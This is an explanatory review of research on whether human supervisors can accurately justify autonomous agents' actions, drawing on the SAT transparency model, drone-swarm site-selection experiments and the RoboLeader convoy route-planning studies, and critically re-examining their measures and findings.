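# Can human supervisors give accurate reasons for an autonomous agent's actions?

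## What it means to justify an agent's action

In supervisory control, a machine acts largely on its own while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Examples include a power plant run by computer, a group of drones on patrol, and a language model that carries out tasks in a web browser. Researchers usually call the machine, or the software that directs it, an agent, and the person a supervisor or operator.

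*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides the supervisor's job into six tasks: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring how it carries out the instructions, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience. The supervisor steers by hand mainly when something has gone wrong. One of the main aims in military aviation is for a single operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*). *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the usual design, which leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. These tend to be the cases the machine handles worst.

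A supervisor needs to know the reasons for an agent's actions, most urgently to decide whether to intervene. When an unmanned truck turns off its planned road, the turn may be a fault or a sensible response to something ahead, and the two look alike on a map. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, expect that seeing the agent's reasoning will help supervisors make this decision. Knowing the reasons also helps supervisors predict what agents will do. Nobody can watch eight vehicles closely, but someone who knows why each one acts as it does can guess which will need help next.

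Somebody has to answer for the result of an agent's action. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) imagine a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another, and whose commander then asks for a justification. They want the robot to supply one, but the commander may well have to pass it on. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) hold that when an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy. That standard is demanding, given how supervisors often work. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it.

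### What the supervisor has to know

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe the supervisor's knowledge with two concepts. One is situation awareness, which has three levels in Mica Endsley's 1995 account: perceiving the basic facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The supervisor of the truck perceives that it has turned south, understands that it is avoiding a traffic jam, and projects that it will arrive twenty minutes late with enough fuel. A supervisor can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by seeing the turn without knowing the reason for it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) extends situation awareness to the AI system's own status and expected performance, and treats it as critical for effective oversight.

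The other concept is the mental model, a person's working idea of how an agent operates. Andrews, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, define mental models as knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. For example, a supervisor's mental model of the truck might include the belief that it avoids jams whenever the detour is short. A mental model lasts from one trip to the next, whereas situation awareness concerns this truck at this moment and draws much of its understanding and projection from the mental model.

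A supervisor's mental model of an agent can go out of date. The National Academies committee expected this to be a particular problem with systems that keep learning, because their abilities and the kinds of decisions they make change while the supervisor's model stays the same. The supervisor might then give a reason that would have been accurate before the system changed.

### Transparency and the SAT model

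Transparency is the degree to which an interface lets a supervisor see what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Chen and colleagues also treat it as a quality of the interface, but Bhaskara at one point defines it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The first usage is safer for interpreting experiments. A supervisor can miss or misunderstand relevant information on the screen, so researchers need to measure what the screen shows separately from what the supervisor knows.

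The most common scheme for deciding what to display is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It is based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and sets out what an interface must show about the agent to support each one.

Level 1 is basic information about the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions, and it supports perception. Level 2 is the agent's reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it considers when planning, and it supports comprehension. At Level 3, the interface shows projected outcomes, including the consequences the agent predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty in those predictions.

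*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an on-screen display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of foot soldiers. Level 1 of the display shows the robot's location, resources, current goal and what it has detected around it. Level 2 adds the top "motivator" behind its current plan, such as saving time. Level 3 adds the predicted time and resource use. A further version marks uncertainty with a halo around some icons.

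This display separates the levels less cleanly than the model does. The level 1 version already includes the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, so comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2 together does not fully isolate the effect of showing reasoning. The model classes uncertainty as part of projection, but the halos surround icons for things the robot has detected, so they mark uncertainty about present facts. When an experiment reports that "level 2" or "uncertainty" helped or did not help, it is useful to check what participants saw.

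Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the levels of the SAT model are independent, and a supervisor may not need all of them. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough, without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to make people trust an agent more. If the agent is unreliable, a good interface should lower trust. The drawback they expect is that each added item gives the supervisor more to read.

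Level 2 of the model bears most directly on reasons. In an example from the 2018 article, an agent's display shows that its plan respects three constraints. The supervisor knows from an intelligence report, which the agent does not have, that one of them no longer matters, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the display, the supervisor might never have noticed that the plan was worse than it needed to be. The display shows that the constraint shaped the plan, but the supervisor judges, using the report, that it is a poor reason.

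### Three sets of reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on. In its example, a finance minister introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, and that motivating reason doesn't count in favour of the tax.

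The encyclopedia also distinguishes explanatory reasons, using the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him to act, but the fact that he believed in it explains the killing. An explanation can therefore be true even when the consideration behind the action is false.

An explanation of a supervised agent's action gives what in fact led the agent to act, while a justification gives reasons why the action was the right one to take or approve. The two often coincide, which is probably why people confuse them. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) describes a driver who speeds and runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The danger to the friend's life both explains and justifies the driving. Langley still distinguishes the two ideas, saying that an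 agent has "explainable agency" if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and "justified agency" if it also follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. The 2017 paper by Langley and colleagues was less strict and used "justify" and "explain" for much the same ability.

Approving, redirecting or stopping an agent is itself an action, so the supervisor has reasons for it too. Those reasons may differ both from the agent's reasons for its plan and from the reasons that make the plan a good one.

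All three can differ in a single decision. Suppose the truck's route planner proposes leaving the northern road and going south because its traffic data show a jam to the north. The data are an hour old, and the jam has cleared. South is still the right way to go, because a flood has just destroyed a bridge on the northern road. Neither the planner nor the supervisor knows about the flood. The supervisor approves the route because the planner's last twenty suggestions were good and three other trucks need attention.

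That evening a manager asks why the truck went south. The supervisor has heard about the bridge by now, so it is the natural reason to give. It is an excellent defence of the route, but it isn't why the planner chose the route or why the supervisor approved it. A researcher who asked only "why was this the right route?" would score the answer as fully correct.

In the strict sense, a justification is accurate only if its stated reasons are true, support the action, and match what drove the agent's choice. The truck's detour has no such justification. The truck chose it because of a jam that was no longer there, and the bridge, which did support the detour, played no part in the choice. The supervisor could at best give both reasons and say which one drove the choice and which one supports it. So a supervisor's failure to give an accurate justification is sometimes due to the agent. The same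 distinction matters in the swarm experiments, where a person and a group of robots may favour the same site for different reasons.

One objection is that a machine has no reasons to report. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that it is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could ground the attitudes that motivating reasons involve. This is a serious point about the word "reason", but a weaker sense of the word is enough for supervision. Babic and colleagues, who think a decision can earn trust through its justification even when nobody can explain it, use "causal reason" to mean a reason without which an action would not have occurred. An agent has such causes, like a line of traffic data, a rule or a weight on arriving early, whether or not it has attitudes. An account of these causes can be right or wrong, and a plausible story made up afterwards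 does not count. Langley likewise accepts only genuine insight into why an agent acted.

### Four ways to test a stated reason

The most direct test is to compare what the supervisor says with the known mechanism. If researchers wrote the route planner, they know that it weighs traffic and distance and ignores the weather, and they can mark a supervisor's account against the code. Sheridan provides a way to put a number on the match, which he calls calibration: how well the expectations in one model of the world agree with the truth, or with another model. One of his measures is the relative entropy

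C = Σ q log(q / p)

where p is the probability that the person gives to each possibility, q is the reference probability, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. Sheridan had states of the world in mind, but the measure works for causes too. Say the planner turned south because of traffic, so that q is 1 for traffic and 0 for everything else. With logarithms to base 2, a supervisor who was 80% sure of traffic scores 0.32, and one who gave it 20% scores 2.32. Lower is better. A supervisor who ruled traffic out altogether gets an infinite score, which Sheridan thinks is as it should be, since no amount of evidence can revive a hypothesis that someone has given a probability of zero. Confidence alone earns nothing here. He notes that people and machines can act with certainty and be wrong.

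This test requires a known mechanism, and nobody can simply read one off a large neural network. It can also give too much credit to a supervisor who repeats "avoiding traffic" from the screen without knowing when the planner would route through a jam. People do not talk the way code is written, so someone also has to decide whether "it likes quiet roads" is close enough to the mechanism.

Asking people to predict an agent's actions avoids the problem of wording. Langley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict what it will do in new situations, which they consider a more objective measure than ratings of clarity or trust. But a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. The encyclopedia's discussion of luck gives a similar example, in which someone looks at a stopped clock that shows five, when it happens to be five, and leaves on time for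 an appointment. If the planner is avoiding jams but a supervisor believes it avoids hills, the supervisor will still predict its routes correctly as long as the jams are on hilly roads. Researchers can choose test cases in which the rival reasons lead to different actions, such as a jam on a flat road, but this only rules out the rivals they have thought of. Wrong predictions can also mislead, because even a person who understands an agent perfectly will mispredict some of its choices if they are partly random.

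A researcher can also test the supervisor's explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the supervisor says the planner turned south because of the jam, the researcher deletes the jam from the traffic data, leaves everything else alone, and runs the planner again. If the planner now goes north, the jam made the difference. This test applies the "but for" idea, and it can expose the lucky predictor, because flattening the hills doesn't change the route.

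Removing a possible cause to see whether the action changes can miss a real reason when the action has more than one sufficient cause. If the planner would have gone south anyway to avoid a toll, deleting the jam leaves the route unchanged, and the jam wrongly appears irrelevant. The researcher would have to remove both the jam and the toll, then each in turn. It is also hard to keep everything else fixed, since deleting the jam from the map may change the predicted fuel use and arrival time. The result is evidence about the supervisor only if the supervisor named the cause before the test.

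Researchers can also observe whether the supervisor accepts right actions and rejects wrong ones, which they call appropriate reliance. Unlike the previous three checks, this one takes into account whether the action was right. Chen and colleagues describe the possible outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no judgements.

| The agent's action | The supervisor's response | How Chen and colleagues classify it |
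|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use (a hit) |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse (a miss) |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse (a false alarm) |
| Wrong | Overrides it with a correct adjustment | Proper disuse (a correct rejection) |
| Wrong | Overrides it with an incorrect adjustment | Error |

Spotting a bad action and knowing a better one are separate skills, as the last row illustrates. The rows also need separate scores. If an agent is right 90 times in 100, a supervisor who approves every action without looking makes the correct decision 90% of the time but catches none of the ten mistakes.

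Even a supervisor with a perfect score may not know why the agent acts as it does. For example, someone who knows the roads can supervise a route planner well without understanding how it works, by finding the best route independently and approving only the proposals that match.

The scoring also depends on who decides what was right, and on what information. The encyclopedia discusses a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson in which flipping a light switch at home will, through a freak coincidence, burn a neighbour. One ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but there is nothing wrong with flipping it given what anyone could know. Similarly, a supervisor who saw the northern jam clear and sent the truck north before any news of the flood would have had good reasons for the command. A researcher who scored the decision by the state of the bridge would still record it as disuse.

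## Supervising robot swarms that choose between sites

Simulated robot swarms are convenient for studying justification because researchers write the rules each robot follows and can check a supervisor's account against them. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020; published in a journal in 2022), Roundtree, Cody and colleagues had one person at a time supervise four swarms of 200 simulated drones each. Among other things, they wanted to know which combination of swarm software and display would let operators justify their actions accurately.

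The task imitates a honeybee colony looking for a new home. Each swarm has a hub, where its drones meet and exchange information. The drones search the area within 500 metres of the hub for targets, which have values between 67 and 100, and fly back to report them. The swarm should then move its hub to the most valuable target in range and start a second search from there. The operator helps all four swarms choose well and must keep any two from moving to the same target.

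### Three decision models

A drone is always in one of four states. Uncommitted drones explore or wait at the hub. Drones that favour a target go back to check it from time to time and try to recruit others while at the hub. Once 30% of the swarm (60 drones) favours the same target, drones start to commit to it. At 50% they enter the executing state and the swarm moves.

The 30% figure is a simplification. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) gives the full rules, under which each drone detects a quorum when 15 messages in a row support the same target.

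They took the model called M1 from earlier work on bee-inspired swarms. Under M1, the chance that a target's supporters recruit an uncommitted drone is

P = v × n / N

where v is the target's value as a fraction of the maximum, n is the number of drones that favour it, and N is the size of the swarm. Supporters of rival targets can also make a drone give up its choice, with a chance that depends on their own numbers and the value of their targets.

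Distance affects the outcome even though it doesn't appear in this formula and Roundtree and colleagues describe M1 as deciding on value. Drones find nearby targets sooner, and those that favour a distant target spend longer in the air, where they can't recruit other drones.

M2 corrects for distance in two ways. It makes drones that return from a nearby target wait before they start recruiting, and it lets supporters of distant targets recruit more often. The chance of recruitment becomes

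P = (d / d_min) × v × n / N

where d is the target's distance from the hub and d_min is the shortest distance at which a target can lie.

M3 is a baseline in which the drones explore and can favour the targets they find, but don't recruit each other. The swarm cannot reach a decision alone, so the operator has to build up support for a target and then order the move.

Cody and colleagues ran M1 and M2 with and without an operator, and M3 only with one. The best target was 150 metres from the hub in the easy decisions, which came first in a trial, and 350 metres away in the hard ones. The table shows how often the swarm moved to the best target. All the operators included in the table used the abstract display described below.

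| Model | Easy, no operator | Hard, no operator | Easy, with operator | Hard, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70% | 7% | 95% | 56% |
| M2 | 77% | 64% | 94% | 81% |
| M3 | – | – | 96% | 88% |

On hard decisions without a supervisor, M1 usually chose a poor target nearby, even after its drones had found the best one. *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), the journal version of the study, describes M2 as "57% more accurate", meaning 57 percentage points. The correction slowed decisions from 2.5 minutes each with M1 alone to 4.8 minutes with M2 alone.

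Operators kept M1 from getting many hard decisions wrong, mostly by pushing support towards the better target. The more they did this, the more often the swarm chose correctly (r = 0.62). But they didn't necessarily understand M1's problem with distance, because they could see a more valuable target losing and step in without knowing why it was losing.

### Displays and commands

The individual display draws every drone on a map and colours it by state. The abstract display replaces the drones with a box for each swarm. The box has four quadrants, one per state, and each quadrant gets brighter as more drones enter that state. The display shows each target as a square with a green half that brightens with the target's value and a blue half that brightens with its support.

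On both displays, a left click on a swarm outlines the targets within its range. A right click on a target opens a window showing each swarm's percentage of support for it. Value appears only as a shade of green, so an operator who can't tell two shades apart can't use the window to compare the targets' values. Neither display shows how the software weighs value against distance. In terms of the SAT model, operators saw much of the swarm's state but little of its reasoning.

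Operators had three commands:

- *Investigate* makes ten uncommitted drones favour a chosen target, and the operator can repeat it.
- *Abandon* makes a swarm drop a target and ignore it until its next decision.
- *Decide* sends the swarm to a target, but only once 30% of its drones favour that target.

### Testing three reasons for one choice

Suppose a swarm has found two targets. Target A is worth 80 and lies 150 metres from the hub, while target B is worth 100 and lies 350 metres away. The drones fly at 60 km/h, so a round trip takes 18 seconds to A and 42 seconds to B. A gains support sooner, and 40 drones favour it when only 20 favour B.

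Under M1, A's supporters recruit with probability 0.8 × 40/200 = 0.16, and B's with probability 1.0 × 20/200 = 0.10. If A keeps its lead, the swarm moves to A. An operator who has to explain the move could cite A's value, its distance or the way the drones recruited each other.

Value is the wrong answer. B is worth more, and if the two targets had equal values A would have won more easily.

Distance is a better explanation for the swarm's move to A. If B were also 150 metres away, drones would find it as quickly as A, and its supporters would return to the hub as often. Each of them would also recruit more strongly than a supporter of A, so B would probably win. But distance does not justify the move, because the task is to find the most valuable target.

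Recruitment is a harder case. Without it, A might never have reached 60 supporters, so it helps to explain why the swarm moved at all. But M1 applies the same recruitment rule to both targets, so the rule alone can't explain why A beat B. An operator who says "the drones talked each other into it" describes the process correctly but leaves out why the swarm chose A over B.

With the same numbers under M2, A's chance stays at 0.16 and B's rises to (350/150) × 0.10 = 0.23, so support now shifts towards B. The multiplier, 2.33, is also the ratio of the two round trips, so it roughly makes up for the time that B's supporters lose to flying. The main remaining difference between the targets is their value. If the swarm moves to B, "because B is worth more" is close to an accurate justification, though a complete one would mention the correction for distance. However, an operator could give the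 shorter justification just by assuming that the software picks the best target.

Under M3, the operator is the main cause of the swarm's move. If no drone favours B yet, the operator can bring B's support to 60 with six investigate commands, without any recruitment, and then move the swarm with a decide command. The reason for the move is the operator's reason for giving those commands. The operator should be able to state it easily, and it's a good reason if they have read the shades of green correctly.

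Operators of M3 issued an average of 8.7 investigate commands per decision on the individual display and 4.7 on the abstract display. Since 4.7 commands move only 47 drones, some of the support on the abstract display must have come from drones that found the target on their own.

M2 with an operator is the most confusing arrangement to explain. Operators issued about two investigate commands per decision, enough to move 20 drones, and the swarm did the rest. If the swarm then went to the target they had backed, rerunning the decision without their commands would show whether the commands made the difference. M2 chose the best target in 64% of hard decisions alone and in 81% with an operator's help, so the swarm would often have gone there anyway. An operator who says "it went there because I sent it" will be wrong in many of those cases.

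### The experiment and its hypothesis

Roundtree and colleagues analysed data from 56 people, 28 using the individual display and 28 the abstract one. Everyone worked with both models, M2 and M3, and the analysis covers each person's first twelve decisions with each. About once a minute, the experimenters asked a question to measure situation awareness. For example, "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" tests perception, and "Will support for Target 1 decrease?" tests projection.

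The researchers hypothesized that operators who used M2 with the abstract display would be able to justify their actions accurately. They chose this combination because M2 and the abstract display had each done best in earlier analyses. The results supported neither this hypothesis nor a related one, that operators would understand M2 better than M3.

The situation awareness scores alone would not have suggested this. They give the percentage of questions that operators answered correctly.

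| Questions | M2, individual display | M3, individual display | M2, abstract display | M3, abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.3% | 68.2% | 89.9% | 87.2% |
| Perception | 58.6% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Comprehension | 72.3% | 65.2% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projection | 65.5% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 76.8% |

The abstract display scored higher in every row, and all of these differences are statistically significant. Only two differences between the models are significant. M3 led on perception with the individual display, and M2 led on projection with the abstract display.

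Roundtree and colleagues suggest that M2 was more predictable because it matched operators' expectation that the software would choose the most valuable target. This is plausible, but they didn't measure or vary expectations, unlike some later experiments on other agents. It would also be a rather shallow understanding. Someone who believes that swarms go to the brightest green square will usually predict M2 correctly while knowing nothing about recruitment or distance. The same belief would give wrong predictions for most hard decisions by an unaided M1.

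M3's low projection scores may have a simpler explanation. Under M3, support for a target depends heavily on what the operator does next, so operators have to foresee their own commands to four swarms to predict whether that support will fall.

Another reason for the high scores on the abstract display is that more than half of the 24 questions depended on numbers in the information windows, which its operators tended to keep open. Their answers show that they could find facts about the swarms quickly, which a good justification requires, but not whether they could tell which of those facts had caused the swarm's actions.

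### Abandoning the best target

In the most striking result against M2, when operators using the abstract display told a swarm to abandon a target, it was the most valuable one 43.6% of the time with M2 and 21.0% of the time with M3. On the individual display, the rates were 32.4% and 18.6%. Roundtree and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor understanding, and it contributed to their verdict on both hypotheses.

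The 43.6% is a share only of the targets that operators abandoned, and they abandoned very few. With M2 on the abstract display, they issued 0.09 abandon commands per decision, or about one per person over twelve decisions. A separate count of commands to abandon targets that already had some support gives about two per person. The two counts are inconsistent, but both are small. The same operators got their swarms to the best target in 88% of decisions.

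Operators can also be right to make a swarm abandon the best target. Some targets lay within range of several hubs, and operators had instructions to keep two swarms from moving to the same one. If one swarm is already heading to the best target, the operator has good reason to make another drop it. The published rate does not separate such commands from mistakes.

Operators probably made real mistakes too. The researchers suggest that some could not tell the shades of green apart, or lost track while they answered a question. Operators also confused the swarms' Roman numerals with the targets' ordinary numbers. Someone who misreads a shade of green has a sensible reason based on a false premise, whereas mixing up the labels leaves an operator with a good reason for a command they didn't mean to give. Asking "Why did you abandon target 3?" would have distinguished these mistakes.

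### Clicks in place of stated reasons

The study's central limit is that operators never had to state a reason for anything. Roundtree and colleagues inferred whether operators could justify their commands from what they clicked and which windows they had open. They reasoned that an operator who looks up the support for a target before issuing a command may be using that information to justify it.

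When operators using the abstract display issued the command, the abandoned target's window was open 34% of the time with M2 and 27% with M3. On the individual display, it was open 24% of the time with M2 and 8% with M3. The differences between the models were not significant.

An open window is weak evidence of a reason. It may have been open for minutes without anyone reading it, and an operator may have read one that is now closed ten seconds earlier. The window also shows the wrong information, because it gives support and the task is about value. By this measure, an operator who opens the window and then abandons the best target seems better justified than one who sees a dull green square and abandons it immediately.

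The researchers also tested whether clicks correlated with correct answers to the situation awareness questions. On the individual display with M2, people who opened or closed more target windows in the 15 seconds before a comprehension question tended to answer it better (r = 0.37). On the abstract display with M3, people who clicked on swarms more during a perception question tended to answer it better (r = 0.22). Roundtree and colleagues conclude that these operators' interactions were "accurate and justified".

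Correlations of this size are weak support for that conclusion. Even r = 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the ranked scores. Some of the other correlations are in the opposite direction. With M3 on the abstract display, more clicks on target windows correlated with worse answers to perception questions (r = −0.24), and with M3 on the individual display, more clicks on swarms correlated with worse projection (r = −0.33). The study tested dozens of correlations, so a few would look significant by chance.

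For M2 with the abstract display, the combination in the hypothesis, neither kind of click correlated with the accuracy of the answers. In hard decisions, operators who clicked more on target windows or issued more investigate commands got the best target slightly more often (r = 0.17 and 0.20).

Clicking may not reflect reasons at all. The questions came at regular intervals, and the researchers think some operators anticipated them and opened windows to prepare. Those clicks would have had nothing to do with justifying a command.

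The failed hypothesis means only that a set of indirect signs did not favour M2 with the abstract display. It should not count as evidence that the operators were unable to justify what they did. The signs also concern the operators' own commands, and an operator might have had excellent reasons for pushing target B without knowing why the swarm had preferred target A.

The experimenters could have tested the operator's explanations directly in the same simulation. They could have paused it after a move, asked the operator why swarm II had gone to target 8, and compared the answer with the recorded values, distances and support. If the operator named one cause, the experimenters could have changed it and rerun the decision.

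### Practice, place and a puzzling ranking

All operators used M3 last. Those with the individual display had already completed one full trial, with M2. Those with the abstract display had completed two, one with M1 and one with M2; half started with M1 and half with M2. Practice therefore favours M3 over M2, and it may also favour the abstract display.

This matters most for M3's advantages. Operators may have abandoned the best target less often with M3 because the model kept them involved, as Roundtree and colleagues argue, or because they had learned the task by the time they used it. M2's better projection scores are more convincing, since practice should have favored M3.

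On the abstract display, M3 chose the best target in 93% of decisions and M2 in 88%, a small difference. Roundtree and colleagues found it significant, but Cody and colleagues, who analysed the same group of operators with a different test, did not.

Another weakness of the comparison between displays is that participants were not assigned to a display at random. People at Oregon State University used the individual display, and people at Vanderbilt University used the abstract one. The two groups did not differ significantly in spatial reasoning or weekly computer use, which is reassuring.

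But the sessions may have differed between the two universities. With M2, operators were in the middle of an action when questioned 47% of the time at Vanderbilt and 13% at Oregon State. The displays could have caused this difference, or the way the experimenters ran the sessions could have. A gap of more than 20 points in situation awareness is probably too large to come only from differences between the groups, although its exact size means little.

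One of the study's tables contradicts the text about it. At the end of the study, operators ranked the models by how well they understood them. According to the caption, 1 is the best rank, and the worst is 2 for the individual display and 3 for the abstract display, whose users had also tried M1. On the abstract display, M3 has a mean rank of 1 for understanding and M2 has 2.5, so M3 should be the model that operators understood best, but the text says it was M2. The text also names M2 for the individual display, where the mean ranks are 1.21 for M3 and 1.79 for M2.

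Another set of ratings supports the caption's interpretation. After each trial, people rated their understanding from 1 to 7, with 7 the highest. On the individual display, the average rating was 5.9 for M3 and 4.9 for M2. On the abstract display, the two averages were nearly equal.

The abstract display's rankings look wrong for another reason. M3's standard deviations are all zero, so all 28 people must have ranked it third for responsiveness, second for ability to choose the best target, and first for understanding. M2's means and standard deviations are possible only if people split exactly 14 to 14 on each of these questions. The researchers split the same group in half to vary the order of M1 and M2. The rankings may therefore reflect the order of the trials and not anyone's opinion, so it seems safest to ignore them.

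### The companion study and a redesigned display

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compares the two displays with M2 alone and concludes that the abstract one offers better transparency. That conclusion agrees with the situation awareness scores but can't confirm them, because the data come from the same two groups of people. The main study adds M3 to the comparison and no longer finds one combination that is best overall.

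The closest thing to a new test comes from the same research group. In *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024) redesigned the abstract display and tried it with 25 new participants. They replaced the four quadrants with a bar that shows which target leads and how close the swarm is to a decision. A red X now covers each abandoned target, which previously had only a red outline.

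The new display also shows the predicted effect of a command before the operator issues it. One version, called Simple, shows a tick for a helpful command, a dash for a neutral one and a prohibition sign for a harmful one. The other, called Informed, uses arrows to show how the command would change support for the leading target and the likelihood that the swarm will choose the best target.

In the old data, 43.6% of abandoned targets were the most valuable ones, compared with 6.9% with Simple and 13.2% with Informed. Bhagat Smith and colleagues take the drop as a sign that operators understood the swarms better.

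But the new operators also used the abandon command far more, about 1.0 times per decision with Simple and 1.3 times with Informed, compared with 0.1 in the old data. Multiplying these averages by the shares suggests that operators abandoned the best target roughly 4 times per hundred decisions with the old display, 7 with Simple and 17 with Informed. These estimates are crude, partly because they leave out decisions in which the operator gave no command. They suggest that the share fell because operators abandoned many more poor targets, which is sensible, and not because they stopped abandoning the best one.

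Swarms chose the best target in 89% of decisions with Simple and 90% with Informed, about the same as the 88% in the old data. Situation awareness scores were much lower, at about 64% for both new versions compared with 90% for the old display. Bhagat Smith and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions and decisions. One new question was which swarm could select the best site faster if the operator told it to investigate site 16, while an old one was only whether a swarm was likely to select that site. Each swarm now always had at least four sites to choose from, while in the earlier study the number shrank as swarms moved. An investigate command also moved 20 drones instead of 10.

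Their explanation is reasonable, but it applies to the whole comparison. If the task changed enough to lower the scores by 26 points, it may also have changed how people used the abandon command. The only comparison within the new study is between Simple and Informed. In hard decisions, operators of Informed abandoned the best target significantly more often than operators of Simple, who had less information, perhaps because the arrows were confusing.

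The predictions make it even harder to infer operators' reasons from their behaviour. An operator who sees a prohibition sign next to "abandon target 3" can cancel the command without knowing that target 3 is the best one, or how the swarm would have reacted. The signs come from a simple calculation based on the swarm's current state, and Bhagat Smith and colleagues admit that this calculation may often have been inaccurate. Operators who followed a mistaken sign would have had a bad reason for their command, but a record of their clicks would look the same as if the sign had been right.

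## Accepting or rejecting an agent's route and mission plans

The swarm operators in Oregon and Tennessee steered by nudging, so researchers had to guess the reasons behind each command. When an agent proposes a plan and waits for a supervisor to accept or reject it, each decision is right or wrong and easy to score. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two such experiments, from a US Army Research Laboratory project that ran from 2014 to 2016. The agent was RoboLeader, software that plans routes for a convoy and leaves the final decision to a supervisor.

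The simulated convoy consisted of the supervisor's own vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, such as a roadside bomb, a sniper or dense fog. Text messages from command then confirmed them or reported that they had cleared. As the convoy approached, RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the simulation paused until the supervisor accepted or rejected it. Between decisions, supervisors searched the vehicles' camera feeds for threats and answered questions from command.

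RoboLeader made six proposals in each half-hour scenario. Four were right, and two were wrong because the original route had become safe. Over three scenarios, each person judged 12 right proposals and 6 wrong ones, so someone who accepted every proposal would score 12 out of 18.

### What RoboLeader told its supervisors

Each experiment had 60 participants with an average age of 21, recruited through a university in Florida. The researchers assigned 20 to each of three conditions:

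- *Notification only*: RoboLeader recommended a change of route and gave no reason.
- *Reason*: RoboLeader also named the hazard, for example a potential bomb.
- *Reason and time*: RoboLeader named the hazard and added how many hours ago it had received the report.

In Experiment 1, the map showed hazards on the current route only, and the experimenters told supervisors that the detour was at least as safe. In Experiment 2, the map showed hazards on both routes. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, which listed every hazard and whether it had a high, medium or low weight in the recommendation.

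The table gives averages per person. The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire on which higher numbers mean a more demanding task.

| Condition | Wrong proposals rejected (of 6) | Right proposals rejected (of 12) | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, notification only | 2.75 | 0.85 | 7.6 s | 64.7 |
| Experiment 1, reason | 4.86 | 1.10 | 7.5 s | 65.2 |
| Experiment 1, reason and time | 3.35 | 0.75 | 8.1 s | 60.7 |
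| Experiment 2, notification only | 5.00 | 3.75 | 10.9 s | 67.0 |
| Experiment 2, reason | 5.10 | 3.80 | 12.5 s | 62.8 |
| Experiment 2, reason and time | 4.50 | 3.10 | 12.5 s | 61.5 |

A few figures differ slightly between parts of the report, but the overall pattern is the same. For example, a later table lists 0.75, 0.93 and 0.34 for correct proposals that were rejected in Experiment 1.

### Why a short reason helped

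In Experiment 1, naming the hazard led supervisors to reject 81% of wrong proposals, compared with 46% when no reason was given. They also rejected 9% of right proposals, compared with 7% without a reason, but this difference was not significant. So the reason helped them tell wrong proposals from right ones, and didn't just make them reject more proposals overall. It did not increase their decision time or workload.

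Although these supervisors had the best of the three displays, they rated RoboLeader as less usable than the other two groups did, and they trusted it less than the group that saw the time of the report.

The reason contained nothing new, so it is less obvious why it helped. The hazard was already on the map, and command had reported whether it was still there. Wright and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning helped supervisors calibrate their trust in the agent. A simpler possibility is that it showed them what to check. Reading "potential bomb" would prompt a supervisor to recall command's last message about the bomb, which a bare recommendation would not do. Eye-tracking data might have settled this, but the researchers used them to estimate workload and did not examine what people looked at before deciding.

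### Why the time of the report hurt

When RoboLeader added the age of its information, people rejected 56% of its wrong proposals, down from 81%. Wright and colleagues call this complacency, meaning that people go along with a machine without checking it properly. They counted every accepted wrong proposal as a sign of complacency.

Their explanation is that the time was ambiguous. The experimenters told supervisors what the number meant but not how to use it, such as whether to ignore a four-hour-old report of fog. Unsure what to do with the number, supervisors may have deferred to the agent, which at least gave a definite recommendation.

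Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people, but this fits the data less well. The supervisors who saw the time had the lowest average workload in Experiment 1, although the difference was not significant. They also earned six of the twelve perfect scores. The time seems to have confused some people but not others, which might be expected because everyone had to interpret it for themselves.

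The word "complacency" is also stronger than the experiment can support. Supervisors in Experiment 1 had been told that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so an unsure supervisor had a sensible reason to take it, even though accepting an unnecessary detour was scored as an error.

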